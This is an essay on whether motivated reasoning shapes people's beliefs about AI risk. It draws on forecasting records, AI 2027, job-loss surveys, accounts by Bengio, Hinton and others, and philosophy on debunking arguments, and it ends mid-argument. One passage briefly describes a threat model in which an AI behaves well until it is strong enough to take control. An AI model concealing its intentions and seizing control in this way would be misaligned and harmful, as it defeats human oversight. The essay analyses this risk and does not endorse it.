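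The method might hide motivated reasoning. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and the models supplied it on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. This is a fair way to reconstruct an argument, but it fills gaps that might have made a listener suspect that the speaker had started from the conclusion.

Evidence about forecasts and causal claims is harder to interpret than evidence about present facts, and Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking where evidence was harder to interpret. Motivated reasoning would therefore concentrate disagreements in forecasts and causal claims, but so would honest uncertainty, since people have less to argue about when they can look up a fact.

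Small differences in forecasts can also compound into a very large difference in the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each of which depends on the one before. Someone who gives each step a 67 per cent chance arrives at 20 per cent, the concerned group's final median, while someone who gives each step between 18 and 19 per cent arrives at about 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' final median. If a wish for comfort led the first person to lower each estimate by 30 per cent of its value, each would be 47 per cent, which would not seem odd, but the overall probability would fall below 5 per cent. If a tendency towards alarm led the second person to raise each estimate by the same proportion, the overall probability would almost triple.

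A researcher could test for motivated reasoning by hiding which conclusion a forecast supports, since people who don't know this can't bend the forecast towards the conclusion they want. The researcher could ask a random half of a group of experts how quickly AI will improve as part of a questionnaire about computer hardware, and ask the rest the same question after an introduction about human extinction. If experts who dislike the idea of AI risk forecast slower progress only in the second version, something other than the evidence about progress would be influencing their forecasts. The introduction would have to contain no arguments of its own, and experts who have debated the subject for years may see the link to AI risk even in the hardware questionnaire.

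## Comparing beliefs about AI with what happened

Once a forecast's date has passed, people can check it without first agreeing on priors and likelihood ratios, so outcomes are the best benchmark for error. They are poor evidence of motive, because a forecaster can be wrong without being biased, or right by luck despite wishful thinking. Even repeated errors in the same direction suggest a motive only if we know what outcome the forecaster wanted, and researchers seldom ask forecasters about this.

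Forecasters also choose which of their predictions to talk about. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gives the example of Roger Babson, an early-twentieth-century economic forecaster whose method didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his successes. The most useful records come from people who all answered the same questions in advance and had someone else score every question that resolved.

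### Forecasts of AI's abilities

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants disagreed widely about extinction, also included short-term questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
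|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, a mistake that would comfort anyone who fears advanced AI. They also expected green technology to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

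Underestimating AI progress and overestimating progress in green technology together look like wishful thinking, since a worried person might hope for slow AI and cheap clean energy. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. This may be because specialists expect a lot of progress in their own field, whatever they hope for. That would explain the difference between the groups, but not why the superforecasters were also too optimistic about green technology.

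In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The problems change over time and later scores may be lower, but the answer to the 2026 question can't now be less than 33 per cent.

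A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast was off by only about three. It implied about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems in the long run has about a 5 per cent chance of solving at least five out of 15. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single attempt, but a lucky result becomes more likely as more models and problem sets are tested.

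### Forecasters who feared AI

If a tendency towards alarm distorts forecasts, the distortion should appear in forecasts by people who think AI is dangerous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

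| | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
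| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster underestimated AI's hacking ability and overestimated its progress at repairing software. Forecasters also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. This was a small miss, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often, but it was in the direction of underestimating risk. These results don't look like a general tendency to exaggerate danger.

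Forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern about AI. Epoch AI suspects that many of them picked a round number, such as 1 or 2 per cent, without thinking hard about the exact figure. Wishful thinking is another possible explanation, since people who want governments to restrain AI may like to think that the public is about to join them. Forecasters who expected AI to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

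### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described a future in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Early in 2026, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with what had happened. Its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent rather than the predicted 85.

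This was a smaller failure than it appears, because the scenario was faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year but that their median dates were somewhat later. They also graded their own predictions, but they don't seem to have been generous. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a pace of 75 per cent, and they preferred a method that gave a lower figure.

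The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up by November a chance of under 4 per cent. In that case, people best known for an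 alarming forecast would have been using a model that underestimated the speed-up.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also gave a wide range, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

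In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on everyday work inside two other companies to reach a very different conclusion. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, the original scenario overestimates the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. He adds that the scenario's forecasters had expected some gap between benchmarks and real work, but not one this large.

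Naam and METR could both be right, since AI may speed up a company's research while still failing at long, messy tasks. But a reader who hopes *AI 2027* was scaremongering can cite the failures, and one who thinks it was prophetic can cite the speed-up, so motivated reasoning can affect how people judge forecasts as well as how they make them. Forecasters can limit this by stating in advance which measure and source they will use to judge the result.

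### Fear of losing a job

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. The researchers also compared occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less, and found no statistically significant difference in how layoffs or job advertisements had changed since the release of ChatGPT. They conclude that the fears "are not borne out".

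It is too early to compare workers' predictions about job loss with what happened. Hartley and colleagues did not ask about job loss in the first wave of their survey, and in the next four they asked only people who used generative AI at work. They first asked all respondents in March 2026, about the period up to March 2028. Even the earliest answers, from about March 2025, cover a period that ends in 2027. The figures on layoffs stop in November 2025. Those on job advertisements stop in February 2025, before anyone had answered the question.

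The layoff data are also consistent with substantial losses. Hartley and colleagues estimate that a ten-point rise in an occupation's predicted use of AI adds 0.14 percentage points to the share of workers who become unemployed each month, though this could easily be due to chance. They can rule out an increase of more than about 0.37 points. Over two years, an extra 0.14 points a month would come to about 3 per cent of workers, and an extra 0.37 points to almost 9 per cent. With a different measure of exposure, based largely on how people actually use AI, they found a significant fall in job advertisements of about 11 per cent for each ten-point rise. They distrust that result because firms already cutting costs may have pushed their staff to use AI.

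Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are correctly predicting job losses that have not happened yet or misreading their experience of the technology. About half of workers put their own risk below 5 per cent, so a minority with very high estimates pulls up the average. If 5 per cent of workers end up losing their jobs to AI, the average forecast will have been four times too high, although about half of workers will have put their own risk below that rate.

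Differences in fear between workers are better evidence about motive than the average level of fear. Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average estimate of 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in less exposed ones. Among people who used AI at work, estimates were 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group. This supports Ford's finding with more precise questions. If dread led most workers to deny the threat, the most exposed workers would probably not report the most fear. If their fears turn out to be exaggerated, wishful thinking is a poor explanation, since few people hope to be laid off. They may have been bracing for bad news, or have seen AI do part of their job and assumed it could do the rest.

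### From errors about AI to beliefs about danger

People can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its danger. The German tax advisers who learned that computers could do more of their work than they had thought then expected higher profits. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought AI would probably surpass people at most work by 2100, yet gave extinction a tiny probability. Someone with such views may not change their estimate of the risk much on learning that AI is progressing faster than expected.

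The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which made it hard for better forecasters to stand out. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

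When people with opposite interests make the same mistake, a shared cause is more likely than a motive. The forecasters who feared AI underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, though they had no obvious wish to play down the industry's growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Old data and cautious growth estimates therefore account for the error. People on opposite sides can still share a motive, since an enthusiast and a critic may both avoid a bold forecast for fear of looking foolish.

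Nobody can score forecasts of extinction the way they can score forecasts of revenue. Harford describes the method of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, as tying a prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. If everyone dies, nobody is left to score the forecasts, so survival is the only outcome anyone can record, and it always favours whoever gave the lowest probability of extinction.

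Survival is also weak evidence. Take the two groups' final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20 and 0.12 per cent. If no existential catastrophe has happened by 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptics will be

0.9988 / 0.80 = 1.25.

Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would favour the sceptics by only 56 to 44 after more than 70 years of waiting.

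### Questions with nearer answers

Tetlock is now involved in a project on smaller disasters, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It uses AI systems to forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, the forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones.

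How much people can learn from years without harm depends on the danger they have in mind. Someone who expects AI to become gradually more harmful should worry less if nothing bad happens for ten years. But someone who expects an AI system to behave well until it is strong enough to take control would expect those years to be quiet whether or not the danger is real.

Researchers can instead ask people how a future finding would change their other forecasts. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants predicted how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society, given various results on tests of its research ability. Only predictions whose conditions are met can be scored. Some of the tournament's questions will also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have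 affirmed by then that AI has reached general human ability. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

Such questions could also provide evidence about motive if people committed to a likelihood ratio before the answer was known. Suppose a woman puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and says the chance of an AI accident killing a thousand people by 2030 is 60 per cent if the world is heading for catastrophe and 20 per cent if it is not. If 2030 passes without such an accident, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and by her own numbers she should lower her estimate to 11 per cent. If the accident happens, the ratio is 3 and she should raise it to 43 per cent.

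A sceptic could make the same commitment from a much lower starting point. If people on either side found reasons to abandon their numbers only when the news didn't suit them, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than any missed forecast, because they would be failing to meet their own standard. They might also have changed their minds because they had learned other relevant things, so researchers would need to compare many people and questions. This test would still not detect a motive that had already shaped the woman's 20 per cent.

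## What people in the AI field say about motives

Some AI researchers have publicly described their own hopes and fears, which can rarely be inferred from a wrong forecast. The best known are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. They shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and in 2023 both began warning that AI could escape human control.

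### Two researchers who changed their minds

Bengio gave his fullest account in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of very capable AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and he came to think with 90 per cent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

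Bengio thinks such a change is difficult because researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they dismiss the thought that it might be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In an interview with Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he called AI companies' belief that their work is inherently beneficial "motivated cognition" and said he had experienced his own research in the same way.

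Bengio's change of mind can be explained without a motive, however. Someone who thinks a danger is a century away can sensibly leave it for later, and should take it more seriously on learning that it may be ten years away. In April 2023 Bengio gave "unexpected acceleration" as his reason, in a remark Matuschak quotes in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*.

Hinton's account of why he changed his mind is mostly about the technology. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said of whether AI would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). MIT Sloan reports that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. In an interview with the writer Joshua Rothman, broadcast in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explained that digital systems share knowledge far better than people do. Ten thousand copies of a neural network can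 each train on different data, then share what they learn by sending the other copies adjustments to their connections. Rothman added that Hinton had once expected such AI to be perhaps 100 years away and so saw little reason to worry.

According to a reporter's record of a 2015 conversation, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070, which broadly supports his later account. But he also said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His wish to make discoveries seems to have kept him working without making him more optimistic, which suggests that someone can have a strong motive to build AI without believing it will turn out well.

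### How far to trust a change of heart

Bengio can remember which arguments he found soothing, information that no survey would have recorded at the time. But people are bad at identifying the causes of their own beliefs, as Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" implies. Hinton told Rothman that writers who settle on a word have no idea why it came to mind and can only make up a partly true story afterwards. His own account of why he came to fear AI may also be only partly true.

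People who change their minds also reinterpret their past in light of their new view. Bengio's explanation of his change of mind has grown over time. In April 2023 he cited faster progress, and in August he added researchers' self-image and his love for his 20-month-old grandchild. By 2026 he said that his old view "exploded in my face" when he thought about his children's future. These accounts are compatible, and some of the added detail may reflect the format, since an essay has more room than a brief remark. But once he believed the danger was real, he had to explain why he had overlooked it. If he still thought it remote, he might remember accepting the same reassuring arguments as good judgement.

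It is hard to find researchers who describe the opposite change, saying that fear or their friends drew them into alarm and that they later retreated from it. Such retreats may still be common, since people who lose interest in AI safety and take another job seldom publish an essay about it, while a famous scientist who turns against his life's work makes news.

The nearest example is Bengio's own partial retreat. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of research at his nonprofit, LawZero, which is working on a "Scientist AI" that would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. He does not attribute his earlier despair to a motive. But his new optimism is also convenient for him, because it makes his project part of the solution and because he wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really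 like to be convinced that we need not worry". By the standard he applied to the companies, his hope deserves as much suspicion as their belief that they are doing good. He admits that few others who work on catastrophic risks share his optimism, and in 2023 he warned that people on both sides, including himself, might be biased.

### Charges against other people

Critics often accuse AI developers of playing down risks to protect their income and their pride in their work. Suleyman's "pessimism aversion" is a version of this charge. Hinton's reason for leaving Google supports part of it. According to *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*, he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and said he couldn't do that while the company paid him. But a salary can keep someone from speaking freely without changing what he believes.

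Income also does little to explain older dismissals of the risk. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting of AI researchers in 2009, when the field was still mostly academic. Bart Selman, who helped run part of it, recalled the general attitude to superhuman AI as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The researchers may have been protecting their pride, but they also had little reason to be alarmed by the AI of the time.

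Others make the opposite charge, that developers exaggerate the danger to advertise the power of their products or to obtain regulations that would burden smaller rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the warnings were marketing. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press to sound reasonable but express their fear in private. If they were using fear as advertising, they should sound more frightened in public. Outsiders have only Coxon's word for the private conversations, although internal messages could confirm it. His reply also doesn't answer the charge about regulation, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still profit from rules that hold back its competitors.

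Critics who think AI is overhyped face a charge much like Turing's, that they deny its abilities because the alternative is frightening. ChatGPT did make mistakes, and looking for failures is a normal way to test a system, so Bengio's first response to it need not have been denial. Thinking that AI works badly can also be frightening, for example to someone who fears that the police will rely on a faulty face-recognition system. Experts can also disagree about the danger without either side being in denial. Bengio says that he and LeCun agree that an existential threat is possible but differ over how soon it might arise and how well industry could contain it, according to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*. These are questions about forecasts and causes, which Koçak and colleagues found to be the main subjects of disagreement in podcast interviews.

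Critics say that people who warn of extinction want status or belong to a movement that funds such warnings. Hinton has gained attention. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* calls him "something of a doomsaying celebrity" and lists his appearances on CNN, the BBC and *60 Minutes*. LawZero's funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on existential risk, as well as the Gates Foundation.

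The timing counts against this charge in both cases. Hinton was already eminent, and he became a celebrity only after he began warning about AI. Bengio became alarmed about two years before LawZero was launched. He has become more hopeful since then, although hope for a technical solution may also appeal to people who fund research into one. Warning about AI also used to be bad for a career. Bostrom told The New Yorker in 2015 that academics avoided the subject because they did not want to be taken for crackpots.

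The charge that self-interest drives alarm about AI is more plausible for people who entered the field after it began to offer jobs and prestige. Self-interest might also explain why someone stays alarmed once her career depends on it. But funders choose people who already agree with them, so a correlation between grants and opinions does not show that the money changed anyone's mind.

### Explanations that work in reverse

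An explanation based on motives can easily be turned against the other side, as happened in an online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. One reader suggested that the concerned experts were drawn to a view that made them important. Another replied that AI developers gain profit and status from playing the risk down, and that the first reader's argument would work just as well against people who worry about nuclear war or climate change. He accepted that motivated reasoning might play some part, but thought such an easily varied explanation was unconvincing without further evidence.

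Suppose a critic thinks that a self-interested company is as likely to play up the risks of advanced AI as to play them down, and that the same is true of an honest company. Whichever a company does, the likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.5, or 1, so its statements about risk are no evidence of self-interest.

The critic could make the theory more specific by predicting that a self-interested company will alarm regulators while reassuring customers. If 60 per cent of self-interested companies would do this and only 10 per cent of honest ones, seeing a company do it would multiply the odds that it is self-interested by six. The critic could also draw predictions from the other charges. If shares in AI companies make people complacent, employees should become more worried after selling them. If grants make researchers alarmed, those who receive one should then raise their risk estimates more than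 similar applicants who were turned down.

### Acting against one's interest

Personal sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements, because insincere people can make the same statements without giving anything up. Suppose that 90 per cent of researchers who sincerely fear AI would say so in public, as would 60 per cent of those who only want attention. A sincere researcher is then 1.5 times as likely as an attention-seeker to give a public warning. If 10 per cent of the sincere researchers would also give up a large sum of money because of their fear, but only 1 per cent of the attention-seekers would, a sincere researcher is 10 times as likely to make that sacrifice. An observer who initially thought sincerity and attention-seeking equally likely would put the chance of sincerity at 60 per cent after the warning alone, and at 91 per cent after the sacrifice alone.

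Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. His post, which had over 115 million views, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months and had the shares as well.

The case is not conclusive, because losing the shares also made Coxon more credible and brought him another headline. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. However, he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's value. Losing the shares would also have mattered less to him if he expected a catastrophe before he could enjoy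 the money, but that would mean he believed his own warning.

Coxon's warning was sincere and more than a publicity stunt, but it was a forecast. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. If pride in his work had determined his answer, he would more likely have said that the problem was under control. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution and may tolerate such candour, so it is hard to judge how much he risked by replying this way.

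The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) involved far more people but much less sacrifice. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the idea of pacing. An employee whose boss had signed risked little by signing too, and might have felt pressure to do so. The list does not show how many colleagues declined.

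The letter committed its signatories to little because it asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, who supports the letter, takes it as unmistakable evidence that many employees are terrified of what might happen next. He also praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, but that makes a signature weaker evidence that the signer is terrified.

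The letter is still evidence against the simplest version of the first charge, since over a thousand people with a stake in the technology publicly acknowledged a real risk that AI could advance beyond human control. One of them, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that companies have an interest in accelerating even if humanity does not, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. But a determined cynic could fit the letter to the other charges about risk, because today's leaders might keep their lead if every company slowed down together, and because two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

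Proof of sincerity would not rule out motivated reasoning, because someone engaged in it believes what he says, unlike someone who lies by exaggerating a danger. As a possible example, Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Their fear may be sincere, but it also gives them a reason to keep doing the work they want to do.

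A sacrifice can even create a new motive. If AI turns out to be safe, Coxon will have given up his shares for nothing, so he now has more reason to hope his warning was justified. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what he believed when he left than of how fairly he will judge new findings.

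## What a motive shows about a belief

Even conclusive proof that a man thinks AI is safe because he can't bear the alternative would not show that AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, instead of examining the evidence for it, is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The man would find safety comforting whether or not AI was safe, so his motive is equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and learning about his motive should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

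In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis named a version of this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father was right, but the boy decided that he didn't need to refute an opponent if he could assume the opponent was wrong and explain the error. Lewis compared this to speculating about whether a man believes he has a large bank balance only because he would like to be rich. Checking the man's figures would show whether he has the money. If the figures are wrong, his wish may help to explain the mistake.

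People often accuse each other of biased beliefs about AI without checking whether those beliefs are false. In his essay on Bulverism, C.S. Lewis describes it as trying to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

Lewis's rule works best for beliefs that someone can check by calculation. Nobody can settle the probability of an AI catastrophe that way, and most people don't have time to work through the arguments. They have to rely on other people's judgement, or on one they made themselves some time ago. A motive matters when it makes such a judgement less reliable, even though it isn't direct evidence about AI.

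### Reasons and other causes

A reason for a belief is a kind of cause. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and also justifies it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. A wish for Tom to have a son could cause the same belief without justifying it.

People can also have good reasons for a belief but hold it because of something else. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She ignores them, tosses a coin, and believes he is guilty because it lands heads. Turri argues that a person believes something for a reason only if the reason causes the belief in the right sort of way, and the juror's reasons did not cause her belief that way.

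An engineer may know strong arguments that AI is controllable but believe it because the thought helps him sleep. His belief may be true, and his arguments may convince a neutral listener, but he formed it badly, because he would have held it even if the arguments had been poor. Someone else may both want to believe that AI is controllable and have a good reason to, either of which would have been enough to convince her. Finding a motive therefore does not show that the reasons had no effect.

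### When the cause of a belief should worry the believer

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) examines when such arguments succeed, starting with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose in 1961 to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the world. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He had apparently accepted the distinction because of where he studied, which is no reason to think it sound.

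The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin responded that Cohen had nothing to worry about, because his arguments for the distinction were either good or bad, and if they were good, he could be glad he had gone to Oxford. Vavova replies that this reasoning would let people ignore overwhelming evidence of their own errors. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

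White accepts that Cohen has some reason for concern, but only because intelligent people with the same evidence disagree with him. In White's view, how Cohen formed his opinion gives him no further reason for concern. Vavova objects that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. This objection matters for beliefs about extinction, which almost everyone dreads. If dread lowered everyone's estimate of the risk by the same amount, the estimates would agree as much as before, but all of them would be too low.

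Vavova imagines an experiment on pet therapy to separate harmless influences from worrying ones. A woman watches a short video, reads some data and becomes convinced that pets relieve the suffering of elderly patients. The experimenters then tell her that hidden cues in the video made half the participants misread the data, and that they can't disclose which half she was in. She can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the half that saw no cues, because that reply relies on the judgement that is in doubt.

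A simple calculation shows roughly how much she should lower her confidence. Say she thought there was a 50 per cent chance that pet therapy worked before she saw the data and a 90 per cent chance afterwards. She should return to 50 if she saw the hidden cues, because her reading of the data is then worthless, and stay at 90 if she didn't. If there is an even chance that she saw them, her estimate should be 70 per cent. If the chance that she saw them is 70 per cent, her estimate should be 62, and if it is 30 per cent, her estimate should be 78.

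Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. If a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats, we have no new reason to doubt our beliefs. We would have a very good reason if the friend admitted to having tossed a coin to decide whether to put us in a vat.

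### A comforting estimate of AI risk

Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and then realises how comforting she finds that number. White's argument implies that she should look at who disagrees with her. If she already knew that some well-informed people say 20 per cent, and had taken their opinion into account, her discovery gives her little further reason to doubt her estimate.

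On Vavova's principle, if someone finds her low estimate of AI risk comforting, that alone shows only that she could be wrong, because people whose low estimates are correct find them comforting too. If she also learns of the shock and loss experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, she has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on any argument about AI. It is a weak reason, because the experimental setting was so different from judging AI risk.

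The size of the correction matters as much as its direction. If comfort has halved her odds, correcting for it raises her estimate from 2 per cent to about 4. If there is only an even chance that it has, her estimate should be about 3 per cent. Moving to 20 per cent would be justified only if comfort had divided her odds by about 12. So even if she is certain that she has a motive, that alone does not justify adopting her opponents' estimate.

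A man whose estimate of 20 per cent has brought him friends and a sense of purpose should do the same calculation. If those rewards doubled the odds he assigns, removing their effect would lower his estimate to 11 per cent. If there is an even chance that they had this effect, his estimate should be about 16 per cent.

White suspects that demanding independent support for our judgements leads to general scepticism, because everyone eventually has to rely on their own reasoning. This objection has force against a stricter principle that would require people to revise their beliefs whenever they lack independent evidence of their reliability. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether new technologies will wipe out humanity, so under the stricter principle everyone would have to give up their estimates, whether they are calm or alarmed about AI. Vavova's version avoids this result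 because it requires revision only when there is positive evidence of error.

The stricter principle rules out estimates of AI risk without providing replacements. Some people might still welcome this result, on the grounds that everyone is too confident about a subject on which nobody has a track record. But being less confident in an estimate of 2 per cent can't simply mean moving it towards 50, since applying the same rule to "AI will not cause a catastrophe" and to "AI will cause a catastrophe this year" would produce absurd answers.

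A person can also keep a belief while examining it. Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that people have a practical reason to do something in response to "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The woman whose estimate is 2 per cent might keep it for now and spend a weekend reading the best case against it.

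### What a listener should make of an interested expert

People who rely on an expert need to know how closely what she says depends on the facts. Take an expert with no stake in the answer who says "safe" with probability 0.9 if AI is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

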